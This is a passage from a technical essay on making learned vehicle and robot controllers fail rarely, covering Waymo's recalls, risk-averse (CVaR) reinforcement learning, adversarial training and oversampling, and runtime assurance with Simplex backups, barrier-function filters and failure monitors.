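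Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. If that is right, the later changes probably worked, because the old rate would have produced over 30 citations by November, allowing for the summer holidays. Citations undercount violations, though, because they miss any that no camera recorded or that police didn't pursue.

The freeway recalls follow a similar pattern. All of Waymo's driverless vehicles had the construction-zone remedy by 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide. The June remedy therefore didn't keep the cars out of closed lanes. It is less clear whether the original fault remained or a different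 one produced similar behaviour. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes the two problems as similar, while Waymo attributes the November recall to unusual circumstances. Waymo has not yet finished the new remedy.

The separate hand-signal recall followed a crash by a Waymo car that had obeyed an officer's signal and then lost sight of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the crash to 8 May and the start of the updates to mid-September, so the cars drove with the flaw for at least four months after it caused the crash.

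A repair should be tested on more than the failures that prompted it. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) apply the pesticide paradox from software testing to driving simulations. A developer who reruns the same tests and fixes bugs until every test passes has removed only the bugs that those tests can find, so slightly different situations may still cause failures. The maker of the braking controller should therefore keep some recordings of unlit trailers out of training and test the repaired controller on them, as well as on trailers that do not appear in its training data.

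In the ten-kind world, repairing the kinds of failure already seen removes about 95% of the risk if repairs always work, and about 48% if they work only half the time. In the other world, even perfect repairs remove almost none of the risk, so how often they work hardly matters.

### Many violations, few severe crashes

Waymo's strongest reply is that severe crashes stayed rare throughout, with about 3 in 271 million miles by the end of June. When Austin complained about the cars driving past school buses, the company answered that its cars had a twelfth as many crashes injuring pedestrians as human drivers would. According to the school-bus report, the sensors and software for avoiding people and collisions kept working while the cars drove past the buses. Neither the fault described in that report nor the closed-lane incidents that led to the November recall caused any collisions.

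A car can brake for a child in the road without determining why the child is there, so a general ability to avoid collisions can make many surprises harmless. A fleet with that ability could have a very long list of possible failures and still be safer than human drivers. People also break the same rules. In the incident of 12 January, five other vehicles passed the bus too.

But the absence of harm in these incidents is weak evidence of safety. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools documented 6. If none of those 25 led to a collision, the chance of one per violation could still be as high as 11%. Passing a stopped school bus is also a tiny share of the driving behind Waymo's injury statistics. Those statistics exclude freeways, so they can't show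 that it is safe to drive at speed through a freeway construction zone with people working in it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of the workers in these zones.

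## Training a controller for its worst cases

Tests and proofs can show that the braking controller fails too often, but making it fail less often usually takes more training. When failures are rare, that training has few examples of them to learn from. If the controller collides once in 10,000 encounters, about 90% of training batches of 1,000 encounters contain no collision, and at the target rate of 1 in 100,000, about 99% contain none. Some training methods give the worst runs in each batch more weight, while others change the simulator so that bad runs become more common.

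### Learning from the worst runs

Many reinforcement learning algorithms use a policy gradient. The controller picks its commands partly at random during training, and the algorithm makes commands from good runs more likely and commands from bad runs less likely. To reduce the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction a of runs, the algorithm uses only those worst runs:

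gradient ≈ 1/(aN) × Σ (Lᵢ − q) × Σₜ ∇ log π(uₜ | sₜ), summed over runs with Lᵢ > q

N is the number of runs in the batch, Lᵢ is the loss of run i, and q is the loss that only a fraction a of the runs exceed. π(u | s) is the probability that the controller picks command u in state s. The algorithm moves the controller's parameters against this gradient. This makes the commands in runs with losses above q less likely, and the change is bigger the further a run's loss is above q.

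Training a controller for its worst cases corrects the weighting problem described at the start. With the scores used there, cutting the failure probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 hardly changes the average score, but it raises the average over the worst 1% of runs by 0.91 points. That is about 90 times the gain from making every stop 1% smoother.

Training on the worst 1% of runs doesn't correct the shortage of collision examples. In a batch of 1,000 runs, the algorithm learns from 10, and in nine batches out of ten, all 10 are rough stops rather than collisions. Learning from rough stops helps if collisions are extreme cases of late braking, but not if the car collides because it failed to detect a trailer.

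Discarding the other 990 runs can also stop the controller from learning what works. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) call this "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. In their maze, the short path to the goal passes a spot where, in 20% of runs, a guard deducts an average of 32 points. The long path avoids the guard and is the best choice when only the worst 5% of runs count. Up to half the runs in a training batch took the long path, but they did well, so none was among the 20 worst runs out of 400. The algorithm learned to avoid the guard by never reaching the goal. Soon the 20 worst runs all had the same score, which made every Lᵢ − q zero, and learning stopped. Bigger batches don't help, because they make it even less likely that a successful run will fall in the worst 5% by chance.

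Greenberg and colleagues' remedy combines two changes to training. The algorithm learns from all runs at first, then gradually narrows to the worst 5% over the first 80% of training. It also uses the cross-entropy method, which O'Kelly and colleagues used to find failures, to make expensive guards more common. With gradual narrowing alone, the agent learned the short path, and with extra guards alone, it still did not learn the long one. It learned the long path when the two changes were combined.

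They also tested the method on a simulated car that had to follow an erratic driver closely for 30 seconds. The leading car braked hard in about 4% of runs, and they trained the controller to do better in the worst 1%. Its average loss over that worst 1% was 28% lower than with the baseline methods. Standard CVaR training did worse on this measure than training for the average score. The improved controller kept a longer distance, which lowers its score because the task rewards following closely. The leading car used the same behaviour model in training and testing, so the result doesn't provide evidence that the controller is safe behind unfamiliar drivers.

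*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) compares several newer remedies. One is return capping, which uses every run but treats all scores above a threshold as equal. Luo and Delage's own method adds a term for individual quantiles of the score, which an algorithm can learn from all the runs. In a maze, a simulated moon landing and a pendulum task, only this method combined high scores with reliably avoiding the risky area. These tests are good evidence of faster learning, but the failures in them were not rare. The danger was a large random reward that the agent received on every visit to the risky area, and training targeted the worst 10% or 20% of runs.

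### Why risk aversion is a form of robustness

CVaR has a second definition, called its dual form:

CVaR_a(L) = max over Q of E_Q[L], where Q(x) ≤ P(x)/a for every outcome x

CVaR is the highest average loss that an opponent could cause by replacing P, the assumed distribution of outcomes, with another distribution Q. The opponent can choose any Q that makes no outcome more than 1/a times as likely as it is under P.

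Controller B from the earlier comparison loses 100 in 0.1% of encounters, loses 1 in 10% of them and loses nothing in the rest. At a level of 1%, the opponent can make any outcome up to 100 times as likely. It maximizes the average loss by making the controller lose 100 in 10% of encounters and 1 in the other 90%. That average is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9, the CVaR calculated earlier.

Controller B's average loss on real roads is therefore at most 10.9 if no outcome is more than 100 times as common there as in the simulator. This is the same limit on the density ratio that was needed to carry a simulated failure rate over to the road, with Γ equal to 1/a. Risk aversion is a form of robustness because a controller trained for a low CVaR in one world also has a low average loss in nearby worlds that satisfy this limit.

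As before, the guarantee doesn't cover anything the simulator leaves out, such as unlit trailers. It can also be very loose. A controller that collides once in 10,000 simulated encounters could collide once in 100 real ones and still meet the condition.

### When the best plan changes halfway

A plan that minimises CVaR at the start of a trip may no longer do so midway. Suppose it rains on 10% of trips, and dry trips incur no loss. In the rain, a car can slow down, which causes a delay counted as a loss of 2, or keep its speed, which causes a loss of 10 on a tenth of rainy trips and none on the others.

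| CVaR over the worst 10% | Slow down in rain | Keep speed in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Judged before the trip | 2 | 1 |
| Judged once it is raining | 2 | 10 |

Before the trip, keeping speed looks better, because the worst 10% of trips would be the 1% that lose 10 and another 9% that lose nothing. Once the rain starts, the worst 10% of rainy trips all lose 10, so slowing down looks better. This reversal is called time inconsistency.

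Static CVaR applies the measure once, to the total loss as seen from the start, so it favours keeping speed. Nested CVaR works backwards from the end and applies the measure again at each step. It gives 2 for slowing down and 10 for keeping speed, both before the trip and in the rain, so the plan never changes. The disadvantage of nested CVaR is extreme caution, because it applies to the worst 10% of the worst 10%, and over 100 steps the opponent in the dual form could make a run up to 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely. A designer would have to choose a much milder level for each step, such as leaving out only the best 1%, which limits the factor to 2.7 over 100 steps.

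Static CVaR is harder to optimise, since solving it one step at a time gives the wrong answer. Luo and Delage explain that the best controller generally depends on what has happened so far. A run that has already gone badly will count among the worst whatever happens next, while a run that has gone well can take a small loss and still not be one of the worst. One solution is to give the controller its running total of losses as an extra input and score it only at the end of the run, but this sparse feedback slows learning. Many practical methods let the controller react only to the current state, which may rule out the best plan.

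When training trades collisions against delay or comfort, as it nearly always does, the braking plan with the lowest CVaR at the start may not be the best one later. If a collision is the controller's only loss and collisions are rarer than a, CVaR is the collision probability divided by a, and the plan with the lowest collision probability at the start stays the best.

### Learning the whole distribution

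Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to predict the average future score from each state. In distributional reinforcement learning, the critic predicts the whole distribution, often as a list of quantiles. For the quantile at level τ, with prediction y and actual score x, training minimises

(τ − 1{x < y}) × (x − y)

At a τ of 1%, the penalty for predicting too high is 99 times the penalty for predicting too low by the same amount. The prediction therefore converges to the score that only 1% of runs fall below. All runs, including successful ones, help train the critic.

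The algorithm can then train the controller on the low quantiles alone. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) does this for a four-legged robot, to prepare it for sudden changes in terrain, pushes and uncertain loads. It applies CVaR in every state instead of once to the whole run. *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a controller with an adjustable risk setting for the four-legged robot ANYmal. When an operator commands the robot to climb a large step, it climbs in the risk-seeking setting but not in the risk-averse one. The risk-averse setting is useful when an amateur is steering, but the robot fails at its task if it does not climb.

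A list of quantiles is too coarse for the braking target. With 100 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest is at about 0.5%. A collision that happens once in 10,000 encounters changes none of them, so even a perfect critic's output would not reflect it. Placing the lowest quantile at 1 in 100,000 would take about 50,000 evenly spaced quantiles, and the critic would still need collisions to learn from. Greenberg and colleagues also found that distributional methods have limitations similar to those of CVaR policy gradients.

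### Extrapolating from milder losses

Another option is to use extreme value theory inside the training algorithm. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, fit a generalized Pareto distribution to all losses above a threshold u and calculate CVaR from the fitted curve:

CVaR_a ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [ 1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ ], where s = P(L > u)/a

σ and ξ are the curve's scale and shape. If 1% of runs exceed the threshold, a batch of 1,000 has about 10 runs to fit the curve to, whereas the worst 1 in 10,000 would on average contain a tenth of a run. An earlier version of the method had to recalculate the estimate separately for each of the controller's parameters, which is impractical for a neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin compute the whole gradient at once. If the curve fits badly, their algorithm falls back on ordinary CVaR.

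They tested it on a financial problem, hedging against rare market movements. The new method lost less than ordinary CVaR training in extreme scenarios and behaved similarly in normal conditions. This doesn't show that it would work as well for a car. With 1% of runs above the threshold and an a of 1 in 10,000, the estimate is u + 3.3σ if the shape is −0.2 and u + 10.7σ if it is 0.2, and 10 runs are too few to tell which shape is right. The formula they use to estimate the shape also never gives a value of 0.5 or more, so it will underestimate the heaviest tails.

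### A test on a real robot

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, keep the average score as the goal and use CVaR as a constraint:

maximise E[R], subject to CVaR_a(R) ≥ β

R is the score of a run, so CVaR here is the average score of the worst fraction a of runs. The constraint requires CVaR to be at least β, and the algorithm raises β as the controller improves. It also raises a penalty while the constraint is broken and lowers the penalty once the constraint holds. Good runs still count through the average over all runs, which reduces the risk of blindness to success, where training overlooks good strategies because it learns only from the worst runs.

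Zeng and Dixit trained controllers on flat ground in a simulator, then tested three of them on a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot. One had a constraint on the worst 5% of runs and another on the worst 25%. The third used PPO, a standard algorithm that maximises the average score. The robot had to walk on flat ground, cross a ramp, and stay on its feet for 80 seconds on artificial grass with soft cones hidden underneath. Training had included neither the ramp nor the cones.

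| Real-robot test | Worst 5% | Worst 25% | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, reward per second | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| Flat ground, time taken (seconds) | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Ramp, success rate | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Hidden cones, success rate | 85% | 60% | 55% |

The most cautious controller earned 22% less reward than PPO on flat ground and took 50% longer. On the ramp, it often failed by not climbing at all, which is much safer than falling. The middle setting was a better trade-off, because it more than doubled PPO's success rate on the ramp and earned only 3% less reward on flat ground.

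Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials for each result, but most of the success rates can't come from 15 trials (all of them could come from 20). With so few trials, the difference between 60% and 55% could easily be due to chance, and even the larger gaps are uncertain.

They also claim nearly twice PPO's average and worst-case performance in unfamiliar conditions. In simulation, the most cautious controller achieved this in two of eight altered environments, one with drifting sensor errors and one with delayed commands. PPO did best in two others, one with a steady slope and one with a change in how strongly the joint motors responded. Training for the worst cases of one environment therefore doesn't guarantee better results in another.

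No single risk level was always best, so Zeng and Dixit added a program that tries the three controllers in turn and increasingly picks whichever earns the most reward. On flat ground and on the ramp, it settled on the highest-scoring controller within about two minutes. On the hidden cones, it ruled out the most cautious controller, which stayed upright most often. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their program accounts for safety only if the reward does. This flaw would be worse for a braking controller, because two minutes of driving would almost never include a collision.

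### Making the simulator harsher

In adversarial training, the opponent from the dual form becomes a second neural network. It controls the disturbances, such as when and how hard the car ahead brakes, and learns to cause the highest loss, while the controller learns to keep the loss low:

min over controllers, max over disturbances, of E[L]

The adversary and the controller usually take turns training. The adversary trains for a while against a fixed controller, then the controller trains against the adversary's latest disturbances. This keeps exposing the controller to difficult situations, and the adversary adapts as the controller improves.

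The opponent in the dual form has a limit on how far it can raise each outcome's probability. A learned adversary usually has a limit on the size of its disturbances instead, so it may rely on a sequence of disturbances that almost never happens. If the car ahead can brake at an impossible 20 metres per second squared, the controller learns to stay much too far back, and if it can brake at only 3, the controller doesn't learn to handle emergencies. The adversary may also settle on one kind of attack, so the controller learns to handle that one and may forget how to handle earlier ones.

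Domain randomisation varies the simulator at random, without an adversary. Each run draws its own tyre grip, sensor noise or brake delay from a chosen range, and the controller has to cope with all of them. Zeng and Dixit varied sensor noise and the robot's joint settings, but they warn that choosing good ranges takes a lot of manual effort. Ranges that are too narrow may leave out the real machine. If they are too wide, a controller that can't tell ice from dry asphalt has to drive as if every road might be icy.

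Plain randomisation optimises the average over all the variations, so a simulated car with weak brakes that appears in 1% of runs has little influence on what the controller learns. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) describes a 2016 method, Ensemble Policy Optimization (EPOpt), that addresses this. EPOpt draws runs from a collection of simulated models and applies CVaR to the results, so the controller trains on the models it handles worst.

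### Putting more danger into each batch

The remaining approach is to change what the training batch contains. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) explains why collecting more ordinary data is so inefficient. In its simplified model of imitation learning, 90% of the examples are routine scenes with two equally good actions, and each recording contains one of the two at random. This randomness adds noise to training even after the network has mastered the routine scenes. Over T examples, the useful signal from a rare case with probability p grows as pT and the noise grows as √T, so the signal stands out only when T reaches roughly 1/p². A case that is 100 times rarer therefore needs 10,000 times as much data.

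The argument uses a very small network and comes from Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance systems and promotes its own solution. But it is consistent with Liu and Feng's analysis. Their filtered gradient estimate removes the noise from ordinary samples, so under their assumptions the amount of data needed grows as 1/p instead of 1/p². Oversampling the rare case can remove most of the remaining growth.

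In the earlier example of a controller that fails only in low sun, putting half of a batch of 1,000 runs in low sun produces about 50 collisions instead of 0.1. When the controller reaches its target of 1 collision in 100,000 runs overall, it still has about 5 collisions per batch to learn from.

Each low-sun run must count as only 1/500 of a run, as in importance sampling, or the controller will train as if the sun were low half the time. It might then brake too readily everywhere else and cause rear-end crashes. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the worst fraction a of runs cuts the variance of the CVaR gradient to at most a times its usual value, provided the threshold q is accurate. When a is 1%, the variance falls by at least 99%, though they achieved a smaller reduction in practice because their sampler could only approximate the worst runs. They also kept all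 weights between 1/5 and 5 for stability. In the braking example, a minimum weight of 1/5 would make low-sun runs count 100 times too much, and the controller would become more cautious than the objective requires.

Oversampling works only for dangers that the sampler can find and produce. Greenberg and colleagues draw 20% of each batch from the original distribution, in case new dangers appear as the controller changes. In the braking example, that is 200 encounters per batch. If the controller also hits an unlit trailer once in 10,000 encounters, only about one batch in 50 would include such a collision among those 200.

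Dense learning also removes uninformative moments within a run. Liu and Feng point out that even a run that ends in a crash may be uneventful until another driver does something dangerous. Dropping the uneventful part leaves a larger share of useful data. However, it is hard to decide which moments matter before the controller has learned to handle them. For example, a rule that keeps only the last two seconds before a crash would discard the earlier moment when the car could easily have slowed down.

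The most direct method is for the maker to search for failures, add them and similar encounters to the training set, retrain the controller and search again. The maker needs to mix the new examples with ordinary ones, or the controller may get worse at routine driving. Each search has to start afresh, because a controller that has learned to handle its old failures may still have others, as Uesato and colleagues found. Even a large supply of examples may not be enough, as Waymo's trouble with school buses suggests.

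### How rare were the failures?

None of these experiments shows that a training method reduces failures at rates near 1 in 100,000. Greenberg and colleagues tested nothing more extreme than the worst 1% of runs, and Luo and Delage nothing more extreme than the worst 10%. Zeng and Dixit's robot failed in 15% to 70% of its trials on the ramp and the cones. None of the experiments used a real car, and only Zeng and Dixit measured success on a real machine in conditions left out of training.

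Controllers can reach such low failure rates in simulation, as Uesato and colleagues' humanoid did, but training methods have not been compared at that level. A tester would need about 2.4 million plain simulated runs of each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting that one method cuts the failure rate from 2 to 1 in 100,000.

A fast simulator can run enough episodes to count rare failures. Zeng and Dixit ran about 600,000 short simulated test episodes for each risk level in each environment, but they reported scores instead of the number of falls. Counting falls in both the training environment and the altered ones would have shown much more clearly whether CVaR training reduces rare failures or mainly common ones.

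## Monitors and backup controllers during operation

If training can't make the braking controller fail rarely enough, the maker can add components that catch some of its failures while the car is driving. Engineers call this runtime assurance. Its main advantage is that the maker has to prove properties of the added components, which can be simple, rather than of the neural network.

### The Simplex arrangement

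In the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, the learned controller proposes an action and a monitor checks whether the machine would still be safe after taking it. If not, a switching rule gives control to a backup controller that engineers can verify by conventional methods. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes. The backup doesn't have to drive well. For the braking car, it might only apply the brakes at full force. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the learned controller as supplying the capability but having only conditional authority over the machine.

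Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that a guarantee of this kind holds whatever the learned controller does. It therefore still holds after a software update, whereas road miles driven with the old version may not count as evidence that the new one is safe. They add that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

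The designer also has to decide when the learned controller regains control. In the traditional design it never does, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The paper's own design returns control once doing so is safe and retrains the network after an unsafe command. But if control returns as soon as the danger has passed, the system may switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out brakes and alarms passengers. Many designs therefore keep the backup in control until a separate condition holds, such as a clear road ahead.

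Some backup controllers are too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that instead checks the backup's plan during operation and keeps the last plan that passed in case the next one fails. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft steered by neural networks did not collide, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

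### Switching while the backup can still help

A system that meets its safety requirement now is in a safe state only if it can keep meeting it. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car traveling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Suppose the car ahead has stopped and the braking car is approaching it at 20 metres per second. At a maximum deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop. If the gap is 24 metres, a collision is already certain, even though nothing has visibly gone wrong. A monitor that waited for a visible failure would switch to the backup controller too late to prevent the collision.

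The switch has to happen slightly before the gap shrinks to 25 metres, because the monitor checks only at intervals. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common solution, shrinking the recoverable region by the most that the state could change in one time step. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the learned controller could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared between checks, the car could travel 2 metres before the next check and then need 25.8 metres to stop, so the backup should take over at a gap of 27.8 metres.

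Engineers can calculate the recoverable region in advance, or the car can simulate the backup controller from its current state and check that the car would stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues explain that calculating the region in advance becomes intractable for complicated machines. Simulation works better for them and adapts more easily to new surroundings, but its predictions get less accurate further into the future.

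The safe region depends on road conditions. If rain halves the available braking, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and a monitor set for dry asphalt will switch to the backup controller more than 22 metres too late. A monitor always set for rain will switch unnecessarily on dry roads. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that how well engineers can describe this region limits how good the switching rule can be.

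### Filters that adjust the action

A control barrier function avoids the abrupt switch by changing the learned controller's action as little as possible. It starts from a safety margin h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the car approaching a stopped vehicle, h can be the gap that would remain after full braking:

h = g − v²/16

g is the gap in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. At every moment, the action must satisfy

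dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but the closer it is to zero, the more slowly it has to shrink, so it never becomes negative. Among all the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the learned controller asked for. (Unlike the barrier certificates described earlier, the filter works with any controller it supervises.)

If the car brakes at b metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by v metres every second and the speed falls by b, so dh/dt is −v + vb/8. The condition then becomes

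b ≥ 8 × (1 − γh/v)

If γ is 1 per second, the speed is 20 metres per second and the gap is 40 metres, the margin is 15 metres and the car must brake at 2 metres per second squared or more. The filter leaves a braking command of 3 from the learned controller unchanged, but raises a command of 1 to 2.

Finding the closest permitted action requires the derivatives of h, which are expensive to compute for a machine as complicated as an aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blend the two commands instead:

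command = (1 − λ) × learned command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

λ is close to 0 far from danger, where the learned controller has almost full control, and reaches 1 at the edge of the safe region, where the backup has full control. The table compares the three designs when the learned controller commands a deceleration of only 1 and β is 0.1 per metre.

| Gap at 20 m/s | Margin h | Switch | Barrier filter | Blend |
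|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 35 m | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 40 m | 15 m | 1 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 30 m | 5 m | 1 | 6 | 5.2 |
| 25 m | 0 m | 8 | 8 | 8 |

All three guarantees depend on the model behind them. If the car ahead is still moving, for example, the margin has to allow for how hard it might brake. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and the one in front can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8. It stops in 45 metres, while the car behind, braking at 8, needs 56, so any gap below about 11 metres is unsafe.

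The guarantees also depend on measuring the gap correctly. If the sensors miss an unlit trailer and detect only the next vehicle, 100 metres further on, the margin looks ample and the filter does not intervene. Barrier functions protect against bad decisions when the road is perceived correctly, but many of the failures in this example come from perception errors.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and coming failures

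Other monitors try to recognise situations that the learned controller can't handle reliably. A novelty detector compares each input with the training data, usually through the network's internal representations. The National Academies warn that a network learns to represent only the features that its training task required. For example, if trailers differ from everything else in some feature that never varied in training, the network may represent a trailer much like open road, and the detector will not flag it.

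An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to failure. *SAFE* (2025) deals with vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions. These models succeed at 80% to 90% of familiar tasks and 30% to 60% of new ones, so a monitor that stopped the robot whenever a task was new would often stop it unnecessarily. SAFE instead trains a small network on both successful and failed runs. The network uses the robot model's internal activations to compute a failure score in less than a millisecond.

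Somebody then has to decide how high a score should trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction is a way to set the threshold from examples without assuming anything about the shape of the scores' distribution. In the simplest version, an engineer collects 99 successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the 95th of these scores in ascending order. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5%. In general,

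P(no alarm | the run succeeds) ≥ 1 − α

SAFE's threshold varies over the course of a run, but its guarantee has the same form. The guarantee only limits how often the monitor interrupts runs that would have succeeded, so a monitor that raised alarms at random in 5% of runs would also satisfy it.

The guarantee requires new successful runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of conditions. It also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 runs and an α of 5%, the false-alarm rate of a particular threshold will usually be between 2% and 10%. Even when the overall rate is right, false alarms could be far more frequent in some conditions, such as rain, than in others.

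When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor's false-alarm rate is only 1%. Suppose the braking controller fails once in 10,000 encounters, and its monitor catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other encounters. In 10,000 encounters, the monitor would raise about 100 false alarms and 0.95 true ones, or about 105 false alarms for every true one. The fleet would have 40 false alarms a week and a true alarm every two and a half weeks.

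Current failure detectors for robots are far below even that standard. Across four simulated benchmarks, the better version of SAFE scored a failed run higher than a successful one 78% of the time on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 74% for the best earlier method and 50% for guessing. If the scores of failed and successful runs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with the 78% result would catch only 11% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 1%. To catch 95%, it would have to raise an alarm in 71% of successful runs. The braking monitor in the example would need to score a failed run higher than a successful one about 99.7% of the time.

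SAFE also sets its thresholds on familiar tasks and applies them to unfamiliar ones, where exchangeability no longer holds. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this weakness by also training and calibrating the detector on deliberately altered situations, which should help with changes similar to those alterations. *FailureSpot* (2026) tries to identify the moment when a run starts to fail, but again calibrates on successful runs of familiar tasks. Its tests cover nominal false-alarm levels from 2% to 90%. Even at 2%, the braking fleet would have 80 false alarms a week.

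Timing also matters. In simulation, SAFE sometimes detected trouble before a human judged that the run had failed. In two examples on a real robot, it raised the alarm after the object had slipped from the gripper or the robot had frozen. A late alarm is still useful for a robot arm, which can often try again, but an alarm at a gap of 24 metres is too late to help the braking car.

### Adjusting caution as conditions change

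Conformal thresholds become unreliable when conditions drift. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drop the assumption of stable conditions altogether. Their method adjusts a single setting λ after every round, where a higher λ means more risk. For the braking car, λ could determine how closely it follows the car ahead. If the last encounter caused a loss R, the update is

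ℓ = c + max(R − c, 0)/a

new λ = λ − η × (ℓ − r)

a is the worst fraction of encounters that matters, r is the target for conditional value at risk (CVaR), and η sets the size of the adjustment. c is a running estimate of value at risk, which the algorithm also updates each time. The expression for ℓ comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. When ℓ is above the target, the car becomes more cautious.

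Chen and colleagues prove that after T rounds

CVaR of the losses so far ≤ r + C/√T

for any sequence of conditions, even one that an opponent chooses to cause trouble. The losses must have an upper limit, and the system must be able to retreat to a setting with the lowest possible loss. An investor can sell all their shares, and a chatbot can decline to answer. The equivalent for a car is to stay parked.

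The constant C can be very large. If losses run from 0 to 1 and only the worst 1% of encounters matter, the terms in the proof add up to a C of about 2,600. The bound then guarantees an excess below 0.1 only after about 660 million encounters, which would take the fleet more than 3,000 years. This is a worst case. In the published tests, which used the worst 10% to 25% of outcomes, the tail loss settled near its target far sooner.

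A bigger limitation is that the guarantee covers the average over a long record, not any particular encounter. Suppose a collision counts as a loss of 1 and everything else as 0. If all ten encounters on the first foggy morning ended in collisions and the next 999,990 encounters were safe, the system would still meet the target of 1 in 100,000.

The rule also reacts only after a loss. During a long spell without losses, c falls towards zero, ℓ drops below the target, and the rule keeps raising λ. The car would follow more and more closely until a loss occurred. That is acceptable if the losses are mild, such as uncomfortable braking, but not if the only loss is a collision. Chen and colleagues tested the method on filtering toxic text and on dividing money between shares and government bonds, where a system can tolerate the losses it learns from. In the financial test, the tail loss over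 a rolling 180-day period rose modestly during crises such as the one in 2008, but its average stayed close to the target throughout.

### When the monitor fails together with the controller

The value of a monitor depends mainly on whether it works in the encounters where the controller fails. Take the controller that fails once in 10,000 encounters, with a monitor that misses 5% of failures and a backup that fails 1% of the time when it takes over. If all of these are independent, the chance of a collision is

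0.0001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 6 in a million

This meets the target of 10 in a million, even though the controller alone misses it by a factor of ten. Suppose the inputs that cause the controller to fail also cause the monitor to fail half the time.

| Per million encounters | Independent | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Controller failures | 100 | 100 |
| Missed by the monitor | 5 | 50 |
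| Caught, but the backup fails | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Collisions | about 6 | about 50 |

The collision rate is now 5 in 100,000 encounters, five times the target. The monitor cuts the rate by little more than half, so to meet the target, the controller itself could fail no more than about once in 50,000 encounters.

Butler and Finelli's objection to assuming independence is stronger here, because the monitor and the controller often share a camera, and a detector like SAFE takes its input from the network it is supposed to check. If that network doesn't represent the unlit trailer at all, neither the controller nor the detector can respond to it. A monitor that uses radar shares fewer blind spots with a controller that uses cameras, though heavy rain could still affect both.

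If the backup fails 1% of the time, the monitor has to catch at least 91% of the controller's failures to meet the target. To show this with 95% confidence, the monitor has to catch 32 failures in a row. At 21 failures a year, the fleet would need about 80 weeks to collect them, slightly longer than the direct road test of the whole system. Someone would also have to judge what would have happened in each case without the monitor, because the backup's intervention makes that impossible to observe. A simulator can produce failures much faster, but the failures it leaves out are probably the ones the monitor is most likely to miss.

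Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more failures but also cause more false alarms, which can be dangerous too. If the backup brakes at full force after every alarm, and 1 in 1,000 unnecessary stops causes a collision from behind, a false-alarm rate of 1% adds 1 collision per 100,000 encounters, as many as the target allows for collisions with the car ahead. A gentler first response reduces this risk. The National Academies suggest that a car that can't identify an object 100 metres away should slow down and move closer, where its sensors may recognise it.

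### Evidence from aircraft

The most successful runtime assurance system in service, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path over a stored terrain map, and rolls the wings level and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

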